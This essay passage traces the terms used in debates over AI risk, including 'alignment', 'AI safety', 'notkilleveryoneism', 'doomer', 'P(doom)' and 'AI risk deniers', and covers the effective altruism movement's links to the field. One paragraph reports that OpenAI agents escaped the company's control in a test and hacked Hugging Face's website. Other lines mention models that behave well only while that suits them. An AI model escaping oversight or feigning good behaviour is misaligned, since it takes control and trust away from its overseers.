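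The researcher davidad traced the spread of "alignment" in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem" in November 2014, and Yudkowsky took up the shorter "AI alignment" in 2015. Paul Christiano, an influential researcher, renamed his blog, which had been called "AI Control". A widely read newsletter and the Alignment Forum followed in 2018. Wikipedia's editors switched in April 2020, and by the end of that year there was a popular book called *The Alignment Problem*. OpenAI soon had an alignment team.

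Some people in the same discussion were less sure. The person who started it had seen only people from the LessWrong community insist on "alignment". A lecturer who covered the subject with undergraduates at Smith College preferred "AI safety" because newcomers understood the term.

Nate Soares of MIRI took the opposite view. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), he complained that "safety" made people think a useless but harmless AI would count as success. His own standard shows how far the word had drifted from ordinary usage. He would call an AGI "safe" if it had at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought anyone who could get the odds that low could easily get them lower.

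*Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the newer word "alignment" because people disagree about which values an AI should follow. Its author ran a Twitter poll about aligning an AI with utilitarianism, the theory that right actions produce the most well-being. About 70 per cent of respondents were against it, including, the author suspected, a fair number of utilitarians. According to the post, what people really want is an AI that won't kill them, and "safety" conveys that more plainly.

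### One word, several meanings

"Alignment" was ambiguous almost from the beginning. Russell mainly meant giving an AI good goals, including deference to people. MIRI meant getting good results from powerful AI by any technical means, including limits on what the AI can do. MIRI later illustrated the problem with the deliberately unphilosophical task of having an AI make two strawberries that are identical down to the cell, without causing anything strange or disruptive. Christiano meant an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, and eventually called this "intent alignment" to avoid confusion.

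In the discussion under *A note on terminology*, Christiano argued that MIRI's broad definition of "alignment" had made the word easy for others to stretch. If it covers whatever makes AI turn out well, almost everyone in AI can say they work on it, including people who only make systems more capable. He thought anyone who used the word this broadly had no right to complain when others stretched it too.

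David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, wrote that post and later a two-part history of both words. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he dates the big change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Until then, most AI researchers had considered it silly to talk about what an AI wanted. GPT-3 could translate, but it did not reliably follow instructions, so a user had to write a list of translations such as "Strawberry -> Fraise" and leave the last one blank for the model to complete. Companies turned such models into products by using alignment techniques to train them to act as though they wanted to follow instructions. Krueger writes that problems he and his colleagues had worried about for years went from "being dismissed as nonsense" to being central almost overnight.

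"Alignment" became respectable, but many researchers came to use it to mean getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger objects that this differs from getting it to *want* to do what people want, since a well-meaning system can fail through ignorance. A badly motivated one can presumably also behave well while that suits it.

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger had described "alignment" as the more popular of the two terms and the more specific to existential risk.

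Outside critics disagreed about what was wrong with alignment, partly because they had different meanings in mind. Snoswell (2023), in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, called it a speculative way to think about safety that distracted Silicon Valley from bias, misuse and exploited workers. That complaint fits the older meaning of the term. The complaint in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* fits the newer one. It said alignment was too commercial and that researchers had ended up solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

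Krueger's main worry is that confusion over the word "aligned" makes the situation look better than it is. When a company calls its model "aligned", it usually means that the model seems well behaved to its developers. Proving that it is aligned is a separate problem, which he calls assurance and thinks may be much harder. The word also blurs the difference between a translation app that follows instructions and an agent that people could trust with real power. And a perfectly aligned AI could still serve a company that cares only about profit, or someone planning a coup.

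### "AI existential safety"

Krueger had already helped to promote a more exact name, "existential safety". In 2020 he and Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, published "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety". *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) praised Critch for separating "existential safety" from "safety" in general, and "delegation" from "alignment".

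Adding "existential" to "AI safety" was meant to single out work on extinction risk. By Krueger's account, people worried about extinction had adopted "AI safety" around 2015 because a term that also covered self-driving cars would make them more respectable. It did, but the term then no longer distinguished them from other safety researchers. Yarin Gal, who shared the job of research director with Krueger at the British institute, described his field as AI safety, without "existential".

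Krueger uses "existential safety" for the problem of preventing catastrophe and for the community that works on it. He did not want the new name to become another word for alignment. He thinks researchers should describe their technical work separately, because otherwise people will assume that alignment is the only way to reduce the danger.

Some specialists have accepted the name. Burden and colleagues use it for the whole field in their academic history, and define it as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replying to *Don't call it AI alignment*, accepted "AGI existential safety" as the most popular fairly unambiguous term until someone found a better one.

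The term is long, and as one of Krueger's commenters observed, people easily shorten it to "AI safety", which drops the word that made it precise. "Existential" is also less precise than it looks, since it includes permanent losses that humanity survives.

### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Yudkowsky's next suggestion, "AI notkilleveryoneism", was much blunter. He began to promote it after concluding that "AI safety" now meant short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund, and that appealed to the academic left. Some readers objected that most people called those topics AI ethics.

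Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, describes "notkilleveryoneism" as an attempt at a name that nobody else could take over. Landau-Taylor is a critic of the movement, but the purpose of the name is easy to see. Almost any project can claim to make AI safer or better aligned, but someone who studies biased loan decisions cannot plausibly claim to be stopping AI from killing everyone, and would not want to. The ugliness of the name probably helps too, since companies are unlikely to adopt it to improve their image.

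The same qualities kept "notkilleveryoneism" marginal. It sounds too silly for a government minister to use, as well as for a company, and "Friendly AI" had the same problem. "Notkilleveryoneism" also commits its users to a very specific fear. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe are not confident that a misaligned system would kill everyone, and some on LessWrong advised against the term for that reason.

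Even sympathisers treated "notkilleveryoneism" as half a joke. MIRI (2023) published a post about an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the older name in brackets. A short blog post that spring was titled *AI Notkilleveryoneism*. One of Krueger's commenters said the Alignment Forum should be called something like "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum", if only there were an easier way to say it.

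### Stigma or dilution?

According to the euphemism treadmill, distaste for an idea spreads to each new name for it. "Alignment" instead became more respectable with time, but this may have been because its meaning changed. When "alignment" referred to the fear of extinction, "safety" was the sensible word because it included self-driving cars. By the time Krueger's researcher claimed to do alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", "alignment" had come to mean making chatbots useful, and the researcher was presumably dismissing the fear of extinction. On this reading, the distaste stayed with the fear, as Pinker would expect. The reading is only plausible, since it rests on one remark and Krueger's guess about what the person would have said earlier.

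The other names fit the treadmill less well. Much of the trouble with "Friendly AI" came from the phrase itself, since the commenter who advised British officials could discuss the danger with them as long as he avoided it. "AI safety" got much of its partisan stigma from content moderation and bias work, which its early users didn't have in mind. Too few people used "AI accidents" and "notkilleveryoneism" to show whether those names would gain stigma too.

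Dilution harmed the names that succeeded more than stigma did. Soares said in 2022 that "alignment" was sliding backwards on the "semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a new word. "Alignment" lost its meaning because people liked the word enough to use it for their own work, which is nearly the reverse of the process Pinker described, where a word picks up stigma because people dislike what it names.

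For now, researchers may have to choose between a precise name that few people use and a popular one that becomes vague. One of Krueger's commenters argued that a mainstream word will reliably mean catastrophic risk only once the idea itself is mainstream. Until then, the commenter expected people to start using even "catastrophic risk" for accidents that kill dozens of people.

### If the members will not choose

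Landau-Taylor says members of the AI risk movement abandoned "AI safety" when others took it over, then abandoned "alignment" for the same reason, and now have no agreed name. He therefore calls them "AI Doomers", though he admits this is rude. A critic on LessWrong complained of having to choose between "AI safety", which members called inaccurate, and "doomer", which they called offensive, and thought it was the movement's job to find a better name.

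Landau-Taylor's history is oversimplified. MIRI used "alignment" to replace the term "Friendly AI", not the term "AI safety", and many groups kept using "safety", including the Center for AI Safety, which is on his own list of activist organisations. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader replied "Seems wrong" to his account of the rebranding. Another objected to the idea of a single doomer movement. If there isn't one, it is not surprising that the people he groups together haven't settled on a name.

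The practical complaint is still fair, because a journalist cannot write "people who think AI may cause human extinction" in every sentence, and "AI existential safety community" is not much shorter. Even Yudkowsky's allies were reluctant to say his alternative, "notkilleveryoneism", aloud, while "doomer" was short, vivid and already in use.

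## "Doomer": an outsider label and the attempts to refuse or reclaim it

People on peak-oil forums, internet cartoonists and climate activists all used "doomer" before it was applied to AI, and the forum users called themselves doomers. Landau-Taylor writes that the movement's opponents coined "AI Doomers", and they may well have been the first to combine the two words.

### Doomers before AI

By 2008, some members of internet forums about "peak oil" were calling themselves doomers. They expected oil to run short and industrial society to collapse as a result. One of them, a Canadian, Paul Chefurka, ran a website that encouraged readers to eat lower on the food chain, modify their homes for the collapse and consider not having children. Another, Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, said that "Hard times don't last, hard people do," so his fellow doomers should keep a positive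 attitude.

In September 2018, "doomer" became the name of a cartoon character on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users there had been drawing characters with names modelled on "boomer", each mocking a type of person. The Doomer was a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had "simply stopped trying". The journalist Kaitlyn Tiffany described such doomers as young men who no longer pursued friendships or relationships because they knew the world was ending.

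The climate movement took up the word around the same time. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen published an essay arguing that it was too late to avert a climate catastrophe, and the commentary on it brought "doomer" to a general audience. Some people who agreed with him called themselves climate doomers. Many scientists who wanted climate action thought these doomers were doing harm. The climatologist Michael Mann said a similar paper by the sustainability professor Jem Bendell would lead people to the same inaction as outright denial.

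In the climate debate, a doomer was someone who had given up. Critics of AI safety mostly use the word for people who are campaigning hard, and complain that these people want to do too much. The word still suggests despair, and it rhymes with "OK boomer", the phrase young people use to dismiss their elders' opinions.

The label also connects fear of AI to a long series of failed prophecies. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier predictions of how industrial technology would destroy civilisation, and ends with AI. Past failures are a fair reason to be suspicious of a new prediction, but a weak reason to reject it. The list could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. And whether overpopulation caused mass starvation has no bearing on whether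 a company can control a machine that is smarter than its staff.

### How "P(doom)" supplied the word

"P(doom)" is modelled on the notation of probability theory, in which P(rain) means the probability of rain. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong. For years it was shorthand among regulars there and among AI researchers. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, began to warn about AI. People soon began comparing their estimates. Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio about 20 per cent, while Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 per cent and LeCun's is below 0.01 per cent. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom).

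People's p(doom) figures are less comparable than they look, because people use the term for different probabilities. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) points out that one person may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, while another means the chance that it does so within two centuries. A third may mean the chance that everyone dies if someone builds a superintelligence, which leaves out how likely anyone is to build one. One reader gave the example of Alice and Bob, who both think AI will almost certainly take control of the future from humanity. Alice counts this as doom, so she says 90 per cent. Bob counts only human extinction, so he says 5 per cent, and Alice concludes that he is an optimist.

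King also thought "P(doom)" had made its users easy to mock. It had become a shibboleth, an expression that group members use to recognise each other, and some people had begun to use a high number to start conversations or show that they belonged. Opponents replied with "doomer", which was bound to do better on social media than a complicated philosophical argument. The new word also made people with very different opinions look like one group, so a bad argument from any of them could discredit the rest.

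King calls this complete speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, but it is plausible. Insiders had been saying "P(doom)" for well over a decade before most of the public heard of AI risk, and "doomer" only adds a suffix to their own word. Hostile writers were quick to use it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* mocked the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter and sarcastically envied "AI doomers" for the convenience of having no evidence and no nuance.

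Another of King's readers objected that the belief that AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger group marker than any abbreviation, and a far easier target. This seems right. People who said such things in public were going to be called something rude anyway, and "P(doom)" probably just helped determine the name.

### The views it lumps together

People are called doomers for at least three different views. The mildest is that an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed roughly this when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the risk at between 5 and 50 per cent. A stronger view, common at MIRI, is that catastrophe is highly probable. The third is the policy view that companies should stop developing the most powerful systems, at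 least for now.

People combine these in different ways. Evan Hubinger, quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. He also leads alignment research at Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. Someone else might put the chance at 2 per cent and want all work on building such AI to stop, because a 2 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Very few people hold the view about AI that "doomer" suggests in the climate debate, that catastrophe is certain and resistance is pointless.

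Fortune (2026) used the term even more loosely, describing the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. This would include anyone who thinks that the loss of jobs and privacy from unregulated AI will outweigh its benefits.

A critic who uses one word for all these people can refute the boldest of them and appear to have refuted everyone. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, did this in August 2025 when he wrote, "The Doomer narratives were wrong," in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced with approval. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said that instead the leading models had similar scores, companies kept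 overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things.

If Sacks was right about all of this, he had a good reply to anyone who expected a single AI to race ahead of the others very soon. But plenty of people think that several competing companies could each build something dangerous over ten or twenty years, and they worry partly because close competition gives every company a motive to hurry. Sacks's evidence did not address their view, yet "the Doomer narratives" seemed to include it. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he admitted the situation could change.

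Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces an article for *MIT Technology Review*, describes interviews with Stuart Russell and 19 others who study or advocate AI safety. Sacks and another White House adviser had recently declared them wrong, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users. Most of the people interviewed said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and some were relieved, but they did not think the delay had refuted them. Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said human-level AI would be a huge deal even if it were thirty years away.

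The group's vagueness can also frustrate its critics. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that they want to answer people who accuse their company, Mechanize, of helping to destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to". Someone who refutes a fast take-off can expect to be told that the real argument was always about something slower. That reply will sometimes be true, but it can also be a retreat from the original claim.

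### Amodei's "doomerism"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was more careful than Sacks but still caused offence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he advised people who discuss the dangers of AI to "avoid doomerism". He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, talking like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

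Later in the essay, Amodei argues against the theory that training will inevitably make powerful AI systems seek power. But he accepts what he calls a "more moderate and more robust" version of the pessimists' position. He thinks AI systems develop many kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that this is enough to create an existential danger even if nobody can say exactly how it would happen. He is a doomer by the broader definitions, since he accepts this argument and in 2025 had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

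Harlan Stewart, who works on communications for MIRI, objected to the essay the following month in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast. He said that people in his camp did not believe doom was inevitable: "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing." He also complained that Amodei had not said whom he meant, so nobody could defend themselves. Shapira thought this was deliberate. Amodei had known MIRI's people for years and was familiar with their best arguments, but by attacking unnamed "doomers" he could dismiss those arguments along with the silly ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of attacking anyone who spoke too plainly in order to look like the sensible middle.

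This is partly unfair, because Amodei explains which argument he rejects and which he accepts, and Sacks did neither. A reader could also get the wrong impression from Stewart's own numbers. He put the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90 per cent, but the chance of disaster if someone built it with today's methods at over 90 per cent. Most of his optimism came from the hope that nobody would do so. Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a hurried reader could easily take "everyone dies" as the prediction and miss that Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to stop anyone from building it.

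### The case against saying "doomer"

A LessWrong post argued for dropping the word "doomer". It was aimed more at people in and around the AI safety community who used the word for convenience and meant no harm by it than at hostile strangers on Twitter.

The post first argues that the label turns an opinion into an identity. Someone who says "Given the evidence I have seen, I think AI will probably cause a catastrophe" can later revise that opinion, but "I am a doomer" sounds like a fact about the person. The label also creates a group of non-doomers, and the post mentions "foomers" as well, from "foom", slang for an AI that improves itself very suddenly. Because people tend to share the opinions of those around them, the names soon attach to real social circles, and each circle starts to think of itself as the good one. The post quotes the essayist Paul Graham, who argued that people cannot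 have a fruitful argument about anything that has become part of their identity.

The author allows that "doomer" may have begun without malice, but thinks it now sounds too much like "boomer", and people on Twitter clearly use it to sneer. People who feel mocked are less likely to listen. It also matters that outsiders chose the name, because in most other settings, calling people something they did not pick and mostly have not adopted would seem hostile.

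Lastly, people mean different things by "doomer". The author had assumed it meant someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80 per cent, then asked around at a party and found that other guests defined it differently. The post recommends saying what one means, such as "people who assign 80+% to doom". The author thought the clumsiness of this phrasing might be an advantage, because it discourages people from talking about each other instead of the evidence.

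The point about identity is the most interesting, because it would still apply if "doomer" became a compliment. A blogger's experience gives it some support. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* follows up the blogger's "coming-out post" about no longer being an AI doomer. Hundreds of people had responded to that post, on several websites, by email and on podcasts. The blogger had changed an opinion about a forecast, and people reacted as if the blogger had left a church. But the same would presumably happen to a prominent "AI pessimist" who recanted, so the noun may explain less of the reaction than the post suggests.

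### Replies from people who use it

Several readers disagreed. One thought that social media made people tribal by rewarding them for sharing things with their followers, and that no choice of words would make much difference. Another said the post was too kind. In this reader's view, the purpose of such a label is to reduce a whole argument to something easy to ignore, so anyone who uses it can safely be ignored.

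This second reply is hard to reconcile with how some insiders talked. According to one reader, people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, often said "doomer", and often meant it as a name for a real cluster of views rather than an insult. A reader who used the word this way said the cluster contained several beliefs associated with MIRI, and that "AI pessimist" would capture only one of them.

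Others pointed out that "doomer" is short and that everyone understands it. One asked for a replacement, although the post had already suggested two.

### Neutral substitutes

"AI pessimist" meant someone who thinks the outcome will probably be bad, and "AI concerned" meant someone who thinks it could be bad enough to worry about. Both are more polite than "doomer", but they have problems too. Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are deeply pessimistic about AI but harshly critical of people who fear extinction, so grouping them with Yudkowsky as "AI pessimists" would anger all three.

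The opposite term, "optimist", is just as ambiguous. In another online discussion, a participant who wanted a treaty to prevent superintelligence said he could call himself an "AI optimist" because he thought such a treaty was quite achievable. He added that people who expect AI to wipe out humanity and look forward to it are optimists too. Journalists had called LeCun an optimist and Bengio a pessimist after the two argued on Facebook, although Bengio had recommended prudence and more spending on safety. One reader thought the terms were simple. "It's not that deep," he wrote, explaining that optimists think AI will go well and pessimists think it will go badly.

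Nevin Freeman also looked for an alternative to "doomer" and settled on "AI prepper". A prepper is someone who stockpiles food for the end of the world, so the new label would have revived the old association with peak-oil forums. Another suggestion, "AI strategist", avoids the stigma because it doesn't indicate what the person believes.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed a scale of labels based on a person's estimate of the chance of doom. People who put it below 2 per cent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those between 2 and 20 "AGI-wary", those between 20 and 80 "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80 "AGI-grim". He had separate names for people's views on whether and when anyone should build such a system, because "doomer" conflates the forecast with the policy. His scheme addresses nearly every complaint about ambiguity, but it requires people to remember four new terms and to know someone's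 probability estimate before labelling them.

None of these names had caught on by late 2026. Most of the people concerned would rather be called advocates of AI safety, according to Obsolete, but critics can accept that name and still stigmatise whomever they like as doomers. Pinker (2026) promises in the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Steven Pinker, who named the euphemism treadmill, was replying to Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously. Pinker had begun the exchange politely, but Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. A subtitle like Pinker's separates respectable worriers from doomers and lets the author decide who belongs in each group.

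### "AI risk deniers"

Another way to fight a label is to label the other side. One reader of the LessWrong post imagined that the critics would shrug and say, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". Someone else asked whether anyone had actually done that, and the first reader could recall only one meme, which had enraged one critic.

The term had become more respectable by September 2026, when *The Nation*, an American left-wing magazine, used it in a headline. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another technology company, and that Anthropic and Meta had then made similar disclosures.

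"Denier" has most of the faults of "doomer". Opponents chose it, it expresses contempt, and it groups someone who thinks AI is harmless with someone who accepts a 5 per cent risk for the sake of progress. It also borrows from "climate change denier", which is a weak comparison. Climate scientists largely agree that people are warming the planet, but AI researchers differ on the risk from AI. When a 2023 survey asked them for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disaster within a century, half said 5 per cent or less, but some gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 14.4 per cent. "Denier" would fit someone who insisted that the 2026 hacks never happened, but not someone who disagrees with one end of this range of estimates, because neither end is an established fact.

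Some researchers already use "AI risk sceptic", a milder alternative that a sceptic might accept. "Denier" remains much rarer than "doomer", perhaps because the full label is three words long.

### Doomers by choice

A few people call themselves doomers, most visibly Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. "I myself am a longtime AI doomer," he says in the show's *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, explaining that he has worried about AI since he began reading Yudkowsky in 2007. He plays a jingle before asking each guest for their P(doom), and he billed an appearance elsewhere as *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*. He has also tried to reclaim the word "fearmongering," arguing that some situations call for a little fear.

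He doubts that "doomer" puts ordinary people off, so the label doesn't embarrass him. He says that when he asks strangers with no background in technology whether AI might go rogue and kill everyone, about three-quarters of them nod along. At a talk by the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked about people who fear extinction. The audience laughed, and he concluded that very few "normies" took such people seriously. Neither man had a representative sample. People stopped in the street by a friendly interviewer may nod out of politeness, and an audience that has come to hear a critic of the technology industry has probably heard that talk of extinction is industry hype.

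Shapira puts the probability of doom at about 50 per cent, so "doomer" fits him better than it fits the many researchers who put it at 5 or 10 per cent, but he still has to explain that he wants to prevent doom. Stewart, who puts it at 75 per cent, dislikes the word and tries not to spread it, though he sympathises with journalists who need a quick name for an unfamiliar group. He thinks fighting the label is "kind of a hopeless battle".

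"Doomer" seems to have skipped the middle stage of Popa-Wyatt's model, in which the group takes up the label together. Outsiders now often use it as a plain noun. Wong's (2025) *Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* described doomers as increasingly hard to dismiss. The website Doom or Bloom invites visitors to place themselves on a line between those two words, along with public figures from Yudkowsky to Gebru. Journalists have made the word somewhat less contemptuous by using it constantly, which is different from the group reclaiming it.

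Doomers still draw plenty of contempt, and from opposite directions. Sacks treats them as enemies of the AI industry, and by November 2025 he was talking about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) says that these "wannabe Cassandras" are among the industry's biggest champions. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, likewise links "AI doomerism" to a campaign by billionaires to profit from people's panic. A group that wanted to reclaim the word would have to answer both accusations, and rebutting one tends to make the other seem more plausible.

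### The example of "Luddite"

Critics of technology have been trying to reclaim "Luddite" for much longer. The original Luddites picked the name themselves. In the 1810s they signed threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader, and broke machines that employers were using to cut wages and replace skilled workers. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the army helped suppress the movement. "Luddite" later came to mean a person too foolish or frightened to accept progress.

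The historian E. P. Thompson began to repair the Luddites' reputation in 1963, when he set out to rescue them and other workers from "the enormous condescension of posterity". In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes towards a "neo-Luddite" manifesto. Brian Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) compared the Luddites' employers to today's technology companies. Some critics of AI now proudly call themselves Luddites. In everyday speech, though, "Luddite" is still an insult, or at best a joke people make about their own trouble with technology.

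This is slow progress, and "Luddite" had advantages that "doomer" lacks. Its defenders can argue that the public has the history wrong, because the original Luddites objected to how employers used machines, not to the machines themselves. Once people accept this, the name becomes a fair description of someone who wants workers to have a say in how companies use AI. "Doomer" has no forgotten history that would make it more accurate, and reminding people of the peak-oil forums and the man in the beanie would make matters worse.

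"Luddite" would not work as a replacement for "doomer" either, because many people who fear superintelligence are enthusiastic about almost every other technology. At the end of 2026, the effort to reclaim "doomer" had a podcast but no equivalent of Queer Nation, the activist group whose chant helped reclaim "queer."

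## "Effective altruism": stigma by association

Effective altruists chose their own name. Around 2011 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and their colleagues wanted a name for an organisation that would house their charity projects. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), two months of debate and internal polling left 15 options, including "Alliance for Rational Compassion" and "Big Visions Network", and the voters chose "Center for Effective Altruism". In September 2026 the US Defense Department used "effective altruism" to name an enemy.

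Effective altruism (EA) began as a movement for charitable giving. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Opponents of AI regulation now use the label to discredit people who work on AI safety, including some who have never called themselves effective altruists. Calling someone an effective altruist, unlike calling them a doomer, lets an opponent talk about cryptocurrency fraud or shrimp welfare instead of AI.

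### Money, people and ideas

EA donors did pay for much of the field. The largest is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and says it "jumpstarted" the field (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety has risen steeply. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that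 may be working against their users, was to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three.

These sums are very large for a field this size, but not for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023. Coefficient Giving also funds causes other than AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that it allocated $1 billion to global health charities in 2026.

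Donors' money created careers as well as research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a decade of grants meant to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which produced people to staff AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some of them have moved between organizations in a fairly small field. Luke Muehlhauser, who looked for alternatives to "Friendly AI" when he ran MIRI, now works at Coefficient. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

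The two groups also share a way of reasoning. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says his organisation took up AI when most people found the subject weird, because even a low probability of something that shapes the whole future deserves attention. The same willingness to follow an argument to an unusual conclusion led it to fund work on farm animals, including shrimp. Berger says that being weird is a disadvantage, but that philanthropy exists to support unpopular causes that have a good ethical argument behind them. AI safety researchers now share some of that disadvantage, whether or not they have a view on farm animals.

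Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* that leaders of the movement cared about AI from the start and advertised global poverty because it was easier to explain to newcomers. She cites a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, which distinguishes a "public-facing EA" from a "core EA" with more futuristic aims. This may well be right about how some people recruited, but it is much less convincing about the movement as a whole, since $1 billion is a lot to spend on recruitment, even in a single exceptional year. Coefficient says its health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives.

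### FTX

MacAskill first met Sam Bankman-Fried in 2012. In the podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, he recalls touring universities at the time to give talks for 80,000 Hours, his organisation for people who want careers that do good. Bankman-Fried went on to found FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and became one of effective altruism's biggest donors and its best-known supporter. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

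Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out that many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism during Sam Bankman-Fried's rise and fall. Those who learned the term from reports of the fraud associated it with his disgrace from the start. The name made this worse, because it reminds people that he had promised to do the most good possible and was therefore a hypocrite as well as a crook.

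The fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it does raise a fair question about the movement's judgement of people, which MacAskill has faced in public. On Clearer Thinking, another podcast, he was asked whether EA had made Bankman-Fried a spokesman or he had appointed himself. Bankman-Fried had also put some of his money into work on AI risk, so critics could truthfully connect AI safety with FTX.

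### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction. The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Within two days, people on Twitter had concluded that the dispute was about effective altruism.

*Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described a fight between accelerationists and doomers. Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for "effective accelerationism", a name its supporters coined as a play on "effective altruism". Beff Jezos, a well-known e/acc account, wrote that the side of OpenAI's board had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." The account also said that nobody would ever trust "EAs and Doomers" again and advised companies to choose directors friendly to e/acc. David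 Sacks, then a venture capitalist outside government, wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace the board.

The story had some basis, since Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, had once worked at Open Philanthropy. But people did not divide neatly into the two camps. Lichtenberg, with some surprise, put Elon Musk at the head of the doomers, yet Musk was an ally of Sacks, who was on the other side. OpenAI had also reportedly accepted $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, so EA money had helped to build the company that EAs were now said to be sabotaging.

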